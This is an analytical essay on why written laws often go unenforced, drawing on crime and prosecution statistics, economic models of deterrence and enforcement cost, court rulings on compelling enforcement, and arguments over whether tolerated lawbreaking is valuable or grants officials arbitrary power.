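# The gap between written law and enforcement, and what it means for new technologies

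## Why laws go unenforced and unlawful conduct continues

Every legal system forbids more conduct than its officials punish. The written law, which includes statutes, regulations and ordinances whether or not anyone applies them, covers conduct from homicide to driving a mile an hour over the limit. Police, prosecutors and agencies act on a fraction of the violations and have wide discretion over which ones. The enforcement gap is the difference between the conduct that the written law forbids and the conduct that anyone enforces it against. Some lawyers consider the gap necessary because rules are too blunt to fit every real situation, while others consider it a source of arbitrary power. The gap is particularly relevant to new technologies because people often start using them in ways that an older statute forbids, or arguably forbids, long before any official or court considers the matter.

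A shortage of staff and money explains much of the gap, but officials also do not pursue some violations they could easily prove, and would-be violators watch what officials do and adjust their behavior.

### From violation to conviction

Several people have to act before a violation leads to punishment. Somebody must notice it and tell an authority. Investigators must find a suspect and collect proof. If a specialized agency investigated, it must refer the case to a prosecutor. The prosecutor must then decide to charge, and the defendant pleads guilty or goes to trial. Cases drop out at every stage, and most cases of ordinary crime never reach a prosecutor.

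Police do not hear about more than half of the crimes that US households suffer, so they cannot act on them. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics interviews a large sample of households each year about these crimes, whether or not they were reported. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimated from the interviews that police heard about 48% of violent victimizations and 30% of property victimizations. Reporting depends a good deal on the stakes: police heard about 75% of car thefts, but only 25% of other household thefts. Victims may keep quiet because they fear reprisal, think the loss trivial, or believe that the police would not or could not help.

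Even the estimate of how many crimes occur is uncertain. When the bureau tried a redesigned questionnaire on half of its 2024 sample, it estimated 18.4 million property crimes, compared with 13.1 million from the old questionnaire (Truman and Tapp, 2026, *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*). The new version adds vandalism, which accounts for 1.4 million of the difference; the rest presumably comes from how interviewers ask the questions. A household survey also misses every offense that has no victim to interview, such as a drug sale or a false entry on a permit form, and officials learn of those offenses mainly by looking for them.

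Police do not solve most of the crimes reported to them. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), they cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes that year. Clearing a crime means arresting someone for it, or identifying the offender when something outside police control, such as the suspect's death, prevents an arrest. Multiplying the reporting rate by the clearance rate suggests that police clear about one in twenty household property crimes. This estimate is rough because the survey covers households in 2024, while the police figures cover 2025 and include businesses. The same calculation suggests that police clear somewhat over a quarter of violent crimes other than simple assault.

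The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) tracks the outcomes of about 4.4 million recorded crimes against a person or business. By the end of the year, 7.3% had led to a charge or court summons and 6.9% were still under investigation. Police had closed 40.9% of all cases, and 69.4% of thefts, because they had identified no suspect. Another 39.0% of all cases ended in "evidential difficulties", including when the victim did not want to go on. The charge rate fell from 11.1% in the year to March 2016 to 4.6% six years later, and has since partly recovered.

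Prosecutors, by comparison, filter out a smaller share of cases. In the latest period of the Crown Prosecution Service's *Casework statistics*, prosecutors in England and Wales charged 156,318 of the 235,917 cases they decided, about two thirds, and refused outright to charge in some 35,000. In the United States, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Justice Statistics 2023* reports that US attorneys, who head the federal prosecution office in each district, took 61% of suspects to court in matters that ended in fiscal 2023, and that the median decision took 61 days. The real share is lower because the underlying records leave out matters that the attorneys declined at once, according to the catalog entry for the National Science Foundation's *Federal Justice Statistics Program* data.

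Federal courts closed the cases of 71,866 defendants in the same year and convicted about 91% of them. According to figures that LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, took from the same bulletin, 89% pleaded guilty and 2% were convicted at trial. Because so few cases go to trial, the decision to charge largely determines the outcome, and judges and juries seldom get to say whether a particular use of a statute was sensible.

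### Crimes, regulatory offenses and civil wrongs

Burglary and assault are crimes, but much unlawful conduct is not criminal, or is criminal only in its worst forms. Who can act against unlawful conduct depends on the kind of law it breaks.

| Kind of wrong | Who can bring a case | How sure the court or agency must be | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime (burglary, fraud) | Local, state or federal prosecutors | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Prison, fine, criminal record |
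| Regulatory offense (an unpermitted discharge, an unapproved medical product) | The responsible agency or its state counterpart; prosecutors, usually after a referral | Usually more likely than not; the criminal standard if prosecutors charge | Warning, civil penalty, order to stop, loss of a license |
| Civil wrong (negligence, breach of contract, copyright infringement) | The injured person or company; for some statutes a state attorney general | Usually more likely than not | Damages, court order |

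The same act can be subject to more than one kind of enforcement. A factory that pipes waste into a river without a permit may face a civil penalty from the Environmental Protection Agency or state regulators, and a federal prosecution if it acted negligently or knowingly. The Clean Water Act also lets affected citizens sue the polluter themselves. This legal permission for private persons to sue over violations without waiting for the government is called a private right of action. Many statutes contain none, and since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the US Supreme Court has been very reluctant to infer one that Congress did not write. A private right of action allows lawsuits even when prosecutors are lenient, but without one, the law may go unenforced if the agency does not act.

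Federal prosecutors bring very few serious regulatory cases. TRAC, a research organization that obtains federal case records through freedom-of-information requests, counted 219 new federal prosecutions nationwide in *Government Regulatory Prosecutions for March 2026*, in a category that spans workplace safety, customs, export controls, copyright and money laundering. Of these, 187 began in magistrate courts, which handle minor matters, and about seven in ten of those were for driving offenses such as speeding and drunk driving, mostly on federal land. Prosecutors charged only 32 new defendants in the district courts, which handle serious cases. In 2014, prosecutors declined 49% of regulatory suspects, compared with 17% of matters overall, according to government figures reproduced in *80 Percent of Civil Rights Suspects Declined From Federal Prosecution*, on the blog Crime in America. Regulators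 can also issue warnings and civil penalties without a prosecutor, so the number of prosecutions is a poor guide to how much regulatory law is being enforced.

### How prosecutors choose

Prosecutorial discretion is a prosecutor's power to decide whether to bring charges, against whom and for what. Leider (2021) observes in *The Modern Common Law of Crime* that American courts treat it as a core executive power and almost never review it. Defendants have a constitutional defense if they can show that officials singled them out on a forbidden ground such as race. But when a prosecutor decides not to bring charges, the person spared has no reason to object, and everyone else has little say in the decision.

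Prosecutors' decisions about whether to bring charges can vary widely, even within one office. The US Attorney's Office in Washington, D.C., which prosecutes ordinary street crime as well as federal cases, declined 67% of 15,315 arrests in fiscal 2022, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Most People Arrested in DC Don't Get Charged, Data Reveal*. In fiscal 2025 it declined 19%, its lowest rate in decades, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. No plausible revision of the criminal code would produce a change that large in three years. Discretion in the narrow sense probably doesn't fully explain it either. In NBC Washington's breakdown of the office's reasons, insufficient evidence accounted for 13.9% of cases and prosecutorial discretion for 7.2%, and Matthew Graves, then the US attorney, blamed some of the weak evidence on police staffing and training. The change was also concentrated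 in lesser offenses, which made up about four fifths of the 2022 declinations. The office had prosecuted around 90% of the most serious violent crimes every year since 2016.

Shifts in national priorities can also leave laws unenforced. The Justice Department dropped more than 23,000 criminal investigations in the first six months of Donald Trump's second administration, nearly 11,000 of them in February 2025 alone, according to a ProPublica analysis reported by the Latin Times. The dropped cases included fraud, labor racketeering and terrorism investigations, and they were closed as the department moved resources toward immigration. The department had ordered prosecutors to review every open case from before October 2022, which a spokesperson described as a way to clean up its case-management data. If so, some of those investigations were already inactive, and the policy changed less than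 the spike suggests.

The statute stays in force after a prosecutor decides not to charge, and a successor with other priorities can usually still bring the case within the limitation period, which is five years for most federal crimes.

In 1930 the political scientist Schuyler Wallace published a survey asking district attorneys, the elected local prosecutors who handle most American crime, whether they used their discretion to the point of nullifying archaic or unpopular laws. *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (Murray, 2025) recounts the results. Of the roughly 300 who replied, at least 90% acknowledged that their statute books held many laws they never enforced. More than 70% were not enforcing speed limits as written. Sunday closing laws were enforced even less, and Wallace guessed that bans on adultery and fornication went unenforced in most jurisdictions.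 Prosecutors also named alcohol prohibition, gambling laws, bans on concealed weapons, laws against certain property crimes and civil rights laws as going unenforced. Wallace concluded that nullification was "a widespread and seemingly accepted process of government."

The survey relies on what prosecutors chose to disclose, and Murray points out that it is unclear whether Wallace's article gives the exact wording of the question. But the survey probably understates nonenforcement. The official ideal at the time was that prosecutors must apply every statute in full whenever the evidence allowed, so a district attorney had little reason to falsely report leaving laws unenforced.

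That ideal has since given way to another, under which prosecutors judge each case on its own facts and never exempt a whole category. Critics invoke this standard against reform-minded prosecutors who announce, for example, that they will not charge marijuana possession. Murray argues that prosecutors have never worked this way. Seattle's prosecutors decided decades ago to treat most first thefts of $250 to $500 as misdemeanors, and Chicago's chief prosecutor was later attacked for a similar policy. From 1867 to 1940, Chicago prosecutors almost never charged an abortionist unless the woman died. Through much of the Jim Crow era, local officials rarely held members of lynch mobs accountable.

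Murray finds that leniency follows predictable patterns across vice, property and violent crime. Officials are more tolerant of conduct that stays private, so they leave brothels and discreet affairs alone but make arrests for street prostitution. They go easier on people of higher standing, most visibly in white-collar crime, where proof takes accounting skill that few local offices have paid for. They are also more lenient toward first offenders and defendants who plead guilty.

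Murray's argument depends on defining "categorical" broadly, to cover any predictable leniency toward a defined class of cases, even with exceptions. The ordinary discount for a guilty plea qualifies under this definition. A critic could fairly answer that a habit with exceptions differs from a published refusal. Murray replies that the reformers' policies mostly have exceptions too. Boston's district attorney, Rachael Rollins, listed fifteen offenses that the office would by default decline to prosecute or divert, and one study found that prosecution rates for them fell by only about five percent on average. Some of the historical evidence also doesn't separate prosecutors' choices from those of police. Still, the central finding seems secure that the category of conduct, the setting and the type of offender are better guides to whether a law will be enforced than the text of the statute.

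Prosecutors across the country charge mainly murder, rape, robbery, theft, drug and weapons crimes and drunk driving, and they largely ignore consensual sex offenses, minor speeding and failure to register for the draft. Thousands of independent officials would be unlikely to make such similar choices if each followed personal preference. Leider argues that unwritten conventions constrain them, because jurors balk at convicting people they think blameless, voters punish both harshness and laxity, legislatures control budgets, and federal and local prosecutors can step in where the other has been too lenient. The Washington figures fit this account for serious violence, where charging barely changed. The conventions appear to constrain prosecutors much less in the wide range of mid-level offenses on which the public has no settled view.

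### What a violation costs the violator

Official habits matter to violators because they set the odds. The economist Gary Becker supplied the standard model in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), and later traced the idea to a morning when he was late to examine a student, weighed the price of a parking lot against the chance of a ticket, and left the car on the street. In the model a person breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size:

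expected penalty = *p* × *F*

where *p* is the probability and *F* the fine. Take a $500 fine and odds of 1 in 200. The expected penalty is $500 ÷ 200, or $2.50. If each violation brings in $10, the violator comes out $7.50 ahead on average. Someone who does it 200 times collects $2,000 and pays about one fine.

From the same arithmetic economists derive a rule for setting fines. Let *h* be the harm that one violation does to other people. The expected penalty equals the harm when

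*F* = *h* ÷ *p*

so a violation that does $10 of harm, and that leads to punishment once in 200 times, calls for a fine of $2,000. Everyone who gains less than $10 from the violation will then stop. Those who gain more will carry on, and the economists' rule accepts that result, since the gain outweighs the damage. This suits parking better than it suits assault, where the law means to forbid the act and not to put a price on it.

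Becker also concluded that, because catching people costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few violators and impose ruinous fines on them. Legislatures rarely go that far, for understandable reasons. If the chance of being caught were 1 in 10,000, the formula would require a $100,000 fine for a $10 harm. Most people could not pay that, and many judges would refuse to impose it. The US Constitution also forbids excessive fines, and an innocent person fined by mistake would owe the same amount. Statutory maximums also tend to be fixed dollar amounts, which lose value with inflation. Moreover, reviews of deterrence research, such as Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), conclude that the certainty of getting caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. If that is right, raising the fine *F* cannot fully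 make up for a low probability *p* of being caught.

The model leaves out that people misjudge their odds of being caught, that many obey because they think they should, and that a charge can lead to a lost job or a damaged reputation as well as a fine. These factors mostly encourage obedience, which helps explain why weakly enforced laws still get a fair amount of compliance. They matter least for a person or firm that breaks the same rule thousands of times, knows the odds from experience and feels no shame about it.

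### How toleration breeds violation

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but it depends partly on how many people break the law. Suppose an office can bring 100 cases a year. It catches 10% of violators if there are 1,000 of them, but only 0.1% if there are 100,000. With a $500 fine, the expected penalty falls from $50 to 50 cents, even though the statute, the fine and the staff have not changed.

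The office can in effect impose $50,000 in penalties each year, spread across all violators. If each gains $10 from the violation, they break even at 5,000 violators ($50,000 ÷ $10). If there are fewer, breaking the rule loses money, so some people stop and the risk to the rest rises. If there are more, breaking the rule is profitable, so others join and everyone's risk falls. The same law can therefore lead to near-universal compliance or mass violation, and which one may depend on little more than how many people had started breaking it before enforcement began.

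Restoring compliance is much harder than maintaining it. While violations were below the threshold, 100 cases were enough. To make a $10 violation unprofitable for 100,000 people, the office would need to catch 2% of them, or 2,000 cases a year, which is twenty times its capacity. Criminologist Mark Kleiman's *When Brute Force Fails* (2009) proposes concentrating enforcement on one group at a time and announcing this in advance. If the office says it will spend all 100 cases on a particular group of 4,000, each member faces an expected penalty of $12.50, which is more than the $10 gain. Once most of them have stopped, a few cases are enough to maintain compliance in that group, and the office can move on to the next. This works only if people believe the announcement and cannot easily move from one group to another.

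Other feedback loops also keep laws unenforced. Tapp and Coen note that some victims don't report crimes because they believe the police will not act, and the police then have no report to act on. Jurors and voters who break a rule themselves are unlikely to reward a prosecutor for enforcing it, which would explain how the conventions Leider describes come to protect a common practice. During Prohibition, prosecutors and police in places where drinking was part of local life made little effort to stop it and sometimes took bribes to ignore it.

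However, enforcement capacity can grow if a legislature alarmed by mass violation pays for more staff, or if cameras or software that detect violations cheaply let the existing staff do more. Officials also select their targets, whereas the simple model assumes they pick at random. An office that can bring 100 cases will often bring them against the largest or most visible offenders, who may be almost certain to face a case even while the average violator runs almost no risk.

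### Who can force officials to act

Modern courts have mostly refused to let people who suffer from non-enforcement sue to make officials enforce the law. Such suits were less necessary in the early United States, because crime victims could often begin prosecutions themselves. Public prosecutors took over that power during the nineteenth century, as Murray recounts.

In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), a Texas mother wanted the local prosecutor to charge her child's father with failing to pay support. Texas courts had interpreted the criminal statute as protecting only the children of married parents, and she argued that this discriminated against children like hers. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that she lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. The majority reasoned that winning would put the father in jail but might not bring her any money. It added that a private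 citizen "lacks a judicially cognizable interest in the prosecution or nonprosecution of another", and courts have relied on that sentence ever since.

*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) extended much the same deference to regulatory agencies. Death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection that it had never approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such refusals. It reasoned that an agency knows better than a judge how to weigh its resources, chances of success and other priorities. The Court also thought that an agency coerces nobody when it does nothing, which leaves a judge less to examine. It left room for review where a statute sets guidelines for enforcement, or where an agency adopts a policy so extreme that it abdicates its legal duties.

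State governments have also failed to compel enforcement through the courts. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana challenged federal guidelines that told immigration officers to concentrate on suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and recent border crossers. The states had stronger statutory text than most plaintiffs, because the immigration statutes say that officers "shall" arrest certain noncitizens, and they could show that the guidelines had cost them money. They lost 8–1. Five justices relied on *Linda R.S.* and remarked that no administration had ever had the means to arrest everyone the statutes cover. Three others rejected the suit on different grounds. The five left open whether a suit could proceed if the executive wholly abandoned a statute, or if Congress expressly gave someone the right to sue.

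A person whom officials pursue can contest the case in court, but a person harmed by officials' failure to act must usually find a private right of action or turn to politics. State politicians have recently acted against prosecutors who decline to enforce certain laws. A 2023 Texas law makes it official misconduct for a district attorney to refuse to prosecute a class or type of offense, and a Georgia law from the same year created a commission that can remove prosecutors over such policies. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis removed Tampa's elected prosecutor, Andrew Warren, in 2022, citing a blanket refusal to enforce certain laws, including abortion laws, though Murray notes that Warren's statements on abortion had never become office policy. Such measures do much less about prosecutors who are lenient without announcing it.

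### Countries where prosecution is mandatory

Some countries give prosecutors less discretion than the United States does. Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure requires public prosecutors to act whenever they have sufficient factual indications of a prosecutable offense, a rule known as the principle of legality. For many offenses, a victim whose complaint does not lead to charges can ask a higher regional court to order them, a remedy that the mother in *Linda R.S.* could not get. Italy's constitution also requires prosecutors to bring criminal proceedings. England is closer to the American approach, since its prosecutors charge only when they have enough evidence and think a prosecution would serve the public interest.

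The contrast is narrower in practice than on paper. German prosecutors may drop a minor case if the offender's guilt is slight and a trial would serve no public interest, and they may drop others in return for a payment, often with a court's consent. A separate body of German law leaves the enforcement of regulatory offenses to the authority's judgment. Italian prosecutors have more cases than they can bring and have long worked from lists of priorities. A 2021 reform wrote that practice into law and had Parliament set the general criteria. The German and Italian rules require officials to state their grounds for not prosecuting, and they give prosecutors much less discretion over serious crime. But a duty to prosecute begins only when an official learns of an offense. It does nothing about thefts that nobody reports or burglaries without a suspect, which account for far more lost cases in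 the American and British figures than prosecutors' decisions do.

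## The case for leaving room between law and enforcement

Some lawyers and economists would keep an enforcement gap even if officials had the staff to close it. Legislatures write rules in advance and in general terms, and support for a rule may fade long before anyone repeals it. Enforcing every rule against every violator would therefore punish many people whom hardly anyone wants to punish. Defenders of the gap make four arguments, each of which depends on different facts. The arguments concern cost, mercy, stalled legislatures and what people learn from seeing a rule broken.

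### What full enforcement would cost

The economist George Stigler gave the cost argument for incomplete enforcement its standard form. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, Stigler (1974) assumes that a society wants as much compliance as it thinks it can afford. Enough police could identify almost every speeding car, but at enormous expense. An agency should instead minimize the damage from violations plus the cost of enforcement.

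Suppose 1,000 violations a year do $100 of damage each. The first $10,000 of enforcement prevents 500 of them, the next $10,000 prevents 200, and the third $10,000 prevents 80.

| Enforcement spending | Violations left | Damage | Damage plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $10,000 | 500 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| $20,000 | 300 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| $30,000 | 220 | $22,000 | $52,000 |

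The agency should stop at $20,000 and leave 300 violations alone, because the third $10,000 would prevent only $8,000 of damage.

Stigler objects to Becker's proposal for rare but ruinous fines because penalties have to rise with the seriousness of the offense. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Small offenses therefore need small penalties, and deterring people with small penalties takes a lot of police time. Stigler also counts costs that agencies leave out of their budgets, such as the legal bills of innocent defendants and the compliance expenses of regulated firms.

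Agencies rarely do this calculation. The Federal Trade Commission reported that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 fur and textile plants and settled 213 cases at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overhead. Stigler complains that the commission had no criterion for whether this, about $6,000 a case, was too much or too little. The Secret Service at least knew that the public had lost about $1.7 million to counterfeit money in fiscal 1967, when it spent perhaps $8.5 million on suppressing counterfeiting. Counterfeiters would presumably have printed far more without the agency, so those totals don't prove waste. The test is whether one more dollar of enforcement would have prevented a dollar of loss.

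Full enforcement would plausibly fail that test for speeding or mislabeled furs, though few agencies have measured it. The test is harder to apply to assault, because nobody agrees on the dollar value of the harm. The answer also depends on the cost of detection. If a camera can detect for a few cents a violation that used to take an hour of an officer's time, much more enforcement is justified under Stigler's rule. The other three arguments would still apply if enforcement were free.

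### Rules that cover too much

Aristotle argued for mercy in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A lawmaker has to write general rules, which will get some cases wrong, so whoever meets such a case should decide it as the lawmaker would have if present. A speed limit, for example, applies even to a parent rushing a choking child to a hospital. Legislators can write exceptions, but they cannot foresee every case that needs one, and dishonest violators can falsely claim any exception. Someone who knows the facts of a case must therefore be able to decline to enforce the law.

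The number of modern offenses adds to the need for discretion in enforcement. Marc Levin, writing for the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, describes a practically unlimited supply of arcane regulatory offenses that cover ordinary business and recreation. In his account, lawmakers create the offenses and prosecutors decide which ones to pursue. He thinks they are right not to charge people with adultery.

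This argument assumes that officials look at individual cases, but Murray found that they mostly go by category. The fact that no legislator foresaw a case is a good reason for mercy, but it gives little support for sparing a whole class of offenders whom the legislature plainly had in mind and could have exempted itself. Price (2021) criticizes categorical nonenforcement partly because contested policy aims, more than dispassionate legal analysis, have driven its rapid spread. A defender can answer that a prosecutor with hundreds of misdemeanor files cannot know every defendant, and that a rule of thumb such as leniency for first offenders gets most of the deserving cases right. That seems a fair answer for shoplifting, but it doesn't work for adultery, where the legislature knew exactly whom it was covering, so leniency there needs some other defense.

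### A strict text with a lenient practice

If people know that officials will excuse them, some will take advantage. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, Dan-Cohen (1984) describes how a legal system might be lenient without encouraging this. He starts from Jeremy Bentham's remark that "do not steal" and "punish whoever steals" are two different laws, because they command different people to do different things. Dan-Cohen calls rules for the public "conduct rules" and rules for officials "decision rules."

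Dan-Cohen uses the term acoustic separation for an imagined condition in which the public sits in one soundproof room, officials sit in another, and lawmakers can send each a different message. One example concerns people who commit crimes because someone threatens them. If the law excuses them, others may give in to threats too easily. If it doesn't, judges must punish defendants for yielding to pressure that the judges might not have resisted themselves. Separate rooms remove this dilemma because the public hears only that the act is a crime, while judges hear that they should not punish anyone who acted under duress, and hardly anyone will complain about being spared a punishment they expected.

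Real officials and citizens can overhear each other, but Dan-Cohen thinks partial separation is common, because some messages reach one group more easily than the other. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) gives the example of judges who announce that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then excuse an ignorant defendant in technical language about the mental element of the offense. Dan-Cohen does not assume anyone planned such arrangements, and says that pointing them out may be as much a warning as an endorsement.

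Although Dan-Cohen wrote mainly about courts and criminal defenses, the distinction also applies to policing. The number on a speed limit sign is a conduct rule, and an officer's habit of ignoring small excesses is a decision rule. Drivers have learned about the habit, and in most of the United States they expect no ticket for going 5 to 10 miles an hour over the limit, as Dorf on Law's *Property Outlaws* (2010) observes. If legislators raised the limit by that much, drivers would treat the new number as the baseline. So a strict law can restrain people who know that officials are lenient, as long as they measure the leniency from what the law says.

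Singer (1986), in *On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law*, rejects acoustic separation both as a description of Anglo-American law and as an ideal. Singer argues that the separation ends once a court publishes a decision excusing someone, because the public can read it. Singer thinks the model better describes a totalitarian regime, and cites the Soviet law against "parasitism", which was vague enough to frighten people away from a great deal of conduct, while some court decisions remained unpublished. Dan-Cohen answers that decision rules work perfectly well in law libraries, where professionals look for them and the public does not. That is probably true of obscure doctrines, but it means a company with good lawyers can learn when the law is lenient, while a person without a lawyer knows only the strict rule.

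### When the legislature will not act

The law professor Tim Wu's Slate series *American Lawbreaking* (2007) is mainly about conduct that officials know about, could punish and choose to leave alone. Wu attributes this toleration to political failure. He argues that legislators cannot repeal some outdated laws because the subject is too embarrassing to discuss rationally, or because the people who would gain are too scattered to lobby, so officials adapt the law by not enforcing it.

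Wu's fullest example is obscenity. In 1970 a commission that Congress had set up recommended replacing the obscenity laws with rules to protect children and control public display. President Nixon denounced the report, and the Senate voted overwhelmingly to reject it. Prosecutors pursued obscenity cases vigorously through the 1980s, but in the 1990s they largely gave up on mainstream adult pornography. George W. Bush's first attorney general, John Ashcroft, promised a crackdown, but the number of adult cases fell further. When a new US attorney in Miami called obscenity a top priority in 2005, the office's own prosecutors complained to the press. Congress had still not repealed the laws by 2007, but enforcement looked much like the commission's proposal because hundreds of prosecutors, agents and police officers had each decided that other work was more important.

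Stigler had already described the same process with approval. Juries and budget committees can review a policy continuously, and changing the enforcement budget is much easier than amending a statute. Unlike a budget, however, a prosecutor's reluctance to bring cases does not require approval by an elected legislature.

Wu's account works only where the legislature is stuck, not where it has made a decision that officials dislike. The Senate did make a decision in 1970, by a lopsided vote. Opinion may well have shifted by the 1990s without any politician daring to reopen the subject, but the evidence for that shift is mostly the same leniency by prosecutors and juries that it is supposed to justify. Wu also overestimated how stuck politics was. Wu called it unimaginable in the series that a leading presidential candidate would endorse a "free weed" movement. Five years later, voters in Colorado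 and Washington legalized marijuana, and in 2024 the Democratic nominee, Kamala Harris, campaigned on legalizing it nationally.

Copyright is somewhat different, because the owner of the infringed work usually decides whether to sue. *Tolerated Use* (2007), Wu's installment on the subject, describes a band that made a video out of clips from the *Die Hard* films. Fox's lawyers ordered YouTube to remove it, and Fox's marketing department then offered the band money to put it back. Such owners can judge their losses better than a prosecutor could. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig asked Wu why anyone should put up with a system that makes fan art illegal and then ignores it, when Congress could legalize it. Wu agrees in principle, but replies that Congress will not pass that reform because media companies are well organized and fans are not. On this view, toleration is second best to legalization,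 and its value depends on Congress really being unwilling to act.

### Learning from violations

The fourth argument is that people learn that a law is wrong partly by watching others break it. In *We Should All Have Something To Hide*, Marlinspike (2013) asks readers to imagine police who catch every offender immediately. With such police, nobody in Colorado would have used marijuana, and few people in Minnesota, which had a sodomy law until 2001, would have known a same-sex couple. Marlinspike doubts that voters could then have come to favor legal marijuana or same-sex marriage, because people form their wishes from experience, which debate cannot replace. In *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions*, Schneier adds that there has to be a period when the conduct is still illegal but increasingly tolerated, so that others can see it and conclude that it wasn't so bad.

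The history of marijuana only partly supports this argument. A commenter in *I think it should actually be possible to break the law* (2016), a MetaFilter discussion of Marlinspike, pointed out that marijuana had not always been illegal, so people had other ways to learn about it. Police also actively enforced the law, making more arrests for marijuana possession in 2015 than for all violent crimes combined, according to a report cited by Fair and Just Prosecution (2017), a group that works with reform-minded prosecutors. The group complains that such arrests take time away from serious crime, so some support for reform came from watching the law being enforced. People could learn that marijuana use was mostly harmless as long as police missed most users, which would have happened without any leniency.

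The years after 2013 fit the argument better. That year, the Justice Department announced that marijuana remained illegal under federal law, but it relaxed its enforcement policy in response to state votes for legalization. Marijuana shops opened, all in violation of federal law. *Federal Nonenforcement in the Face of State Drug Policy Reforms* (Kreit, 2025) recounts that Ohio became the twenty-fourth state to legalize recreational use in November 2023, by which time the legal market was worth an estimated $13.2 billion a year. States that voted later could see the results in earlier ones first, although that doesn't prove that the results changed many votes.

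Sodomy laws provide similarly mixed evidence. When the Supreme Court struck down the remaining ones in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), it noted that the number of states with such laws had fallen from 25 to 13 since 1986. It also noted that even those 13 rarely enforced them against consenting adults in private, so long nonenforcement had become evidence against the laws. But Illinois had repealed its ban in 1961, when few gay couples lived openly, as part of a general revision of its criminal code. Legal reformers there succeeded by arguing that private consensual conduct was not the law's business. It is harder to imagine states legalizing same-sex marriage if voters had not known any same-sex couples.

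These examples are also cases in which lax enforcement turned out well. Decades of lax enforcement against drunk drivers showed Americans how much harm drunk driving did, and states tightened their laws in the 1980s. A defender of leaving room can welcome that too, since people learned something true. But people may not learn this way when they cannot see the harm, as with slow pollution, or do not care about the victims. When Southern officials tolerated lynch mobs, onlookers learned mainly that nobody would stop them.

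### Whether toleration keeps bad laws alive

A common objection is that leniency removes the pressure to repeal bad laws. Ulysses Grant said in his first inaugural address that he knew of no better way to get rid of bad laws than to enforce them strictly. *Uncivil Obedience* describes how some California motorists applied this idea in April 1993. They challenged the 55-mile-an-hour freeway limit without breaking any law, and caused serious disruption and a good deal of rage.

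The objection seems right about laws that punish almost nobody. Adultery was a crime in New York from 1907 until 2024, though prosecutors had almost stopped charging it decades earlier. But the objection seems wrong about marijuana, where arrests continued and reformers kept campaigning. When New Jersey's attorney general told local prosecutors to weigh the damage that a marijuana charge can do, the ACLU of New Jersey applauded and in the same statement called legalization urgent. The state's voters approved legalization in 2020.

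Leaving an unenforced law on the books is risky because courts and officials can still use it. Econlib (2010) argues that it hardly matters whether Virginia's old ban on unmarried cohabitation is repealed, since a law people can shamelessly break with impunity effectively doesn't exist. But in *Bottoms v. Bottoms* (1995), the state's highest court cited the rarely enforced sodomy statute when it denied a lesbian mother custody of her son. Officials can also revive a law quickly. Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the lenient federal marijuana policies with a single memo in January 2018. Cannabis Business Times' *Differing Views* found that some US attorneys embraced the change while others played it down, so a shop owner's risk of prosecution came to depend on the district.

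### Who gets the mercy

Toleration also tends to favor people who are well placed. Wu observes that better-off Americans can get legal substitutes for banned drugs if they have a sympathetic doctor and $1,000 to $2,400 a year for a drug such as Wellbutrin, while poorer people use the illegal versions and risk arrest. Immigration followed the same pattern. Federal officials issued three fines to employers of unauthorized workers in 2004, while politicians focused on the border, where enforcement fell on the migrants.

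The best reply is that strict enforcement would be selective too. Federal agents make fewer than 1% of marijuana arrests, according to Reason's *Did Jeff Sessions' Marijuana Memo Restore the Rule of Law?*, so they have to choose their cases whatever the attorney general tells them. Published criteria would make those choices more consistent. But the public would then know exactly what officials will excuse, which would weaken the deterrence that Dan-Cohen's separate rooms were meant to preserve. The criteria would also look more like the legislation by prosecutors that Price objects to. Defenders of the gap therefore have to decide how much deterrence they would give up to have officials treat people alike.

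## The case that unenforced laws give officials arbitrary power

Officials who can overlook violations can choose whom to punish. Critics of the enforcement gap think this discretion becomes dangerous once nearly everyone has broken some written law, because an official can then pick a person first and look for a crime afterwards.

Robert Jackson, then US attorney general and later a Supreme Court justice, made the best-known statement of this worry in "The Federal Prosecutor", an address to US attorneys on April 1, 1940. The Jackson List's *The Federal Prosecutor in 1940 and in Hope Even Today* (2026) reprints it in full. Jackson did not think officials could close the gap, because even ten times the Justice Department's staff could not have pursued every probable federal crime, and police who strictly enforced the traffic laws would arrest half the drivers on any given morning. He wanted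 prosecutors to select the cases where the offense was most flagrant, the harm greatest and the proof most certain. But anyone who chooses cases can also choose defendants, and Jackson thought a prosecutor had a fair chance of finding a technical violation by almost anybody. He said the greatest danger of abuse lay in "picking the man and then searching the law books". He expected the targets to be unpopular groups, people with the wrong political views and anyone who got in the prosecutor's way.

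Wu's series *American Lawbreaking* opens with a story, which the blog post *Tolerated lawbreaking* (2007) quotes at length, about a game played by staff at the federal prosecutor's office for the Southern District of New York. Over beer and pretzels, someone names a celebrity such as John Lennon or Mother Teresa, and the junior prosecutors have to find a plausible crime to indict that person for. The skill is in finding obscure offenses that suit the celebrity's character and carry long sentences. Examples include "obstructing the mails" and "false pretenses on the high seas", which each carry up to five years in prison.

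Wu told the story to show that Americans like their laws underenforced. Reynolds, in *Ham Sandwich Nation* (2013), pairs it with Jackson's warning and treats it as evidence of how much power prosecutors know they have. The story is weak evidence that prosecutors could convict Mother Teresa, because the players didn't have to prove anything to a jury.

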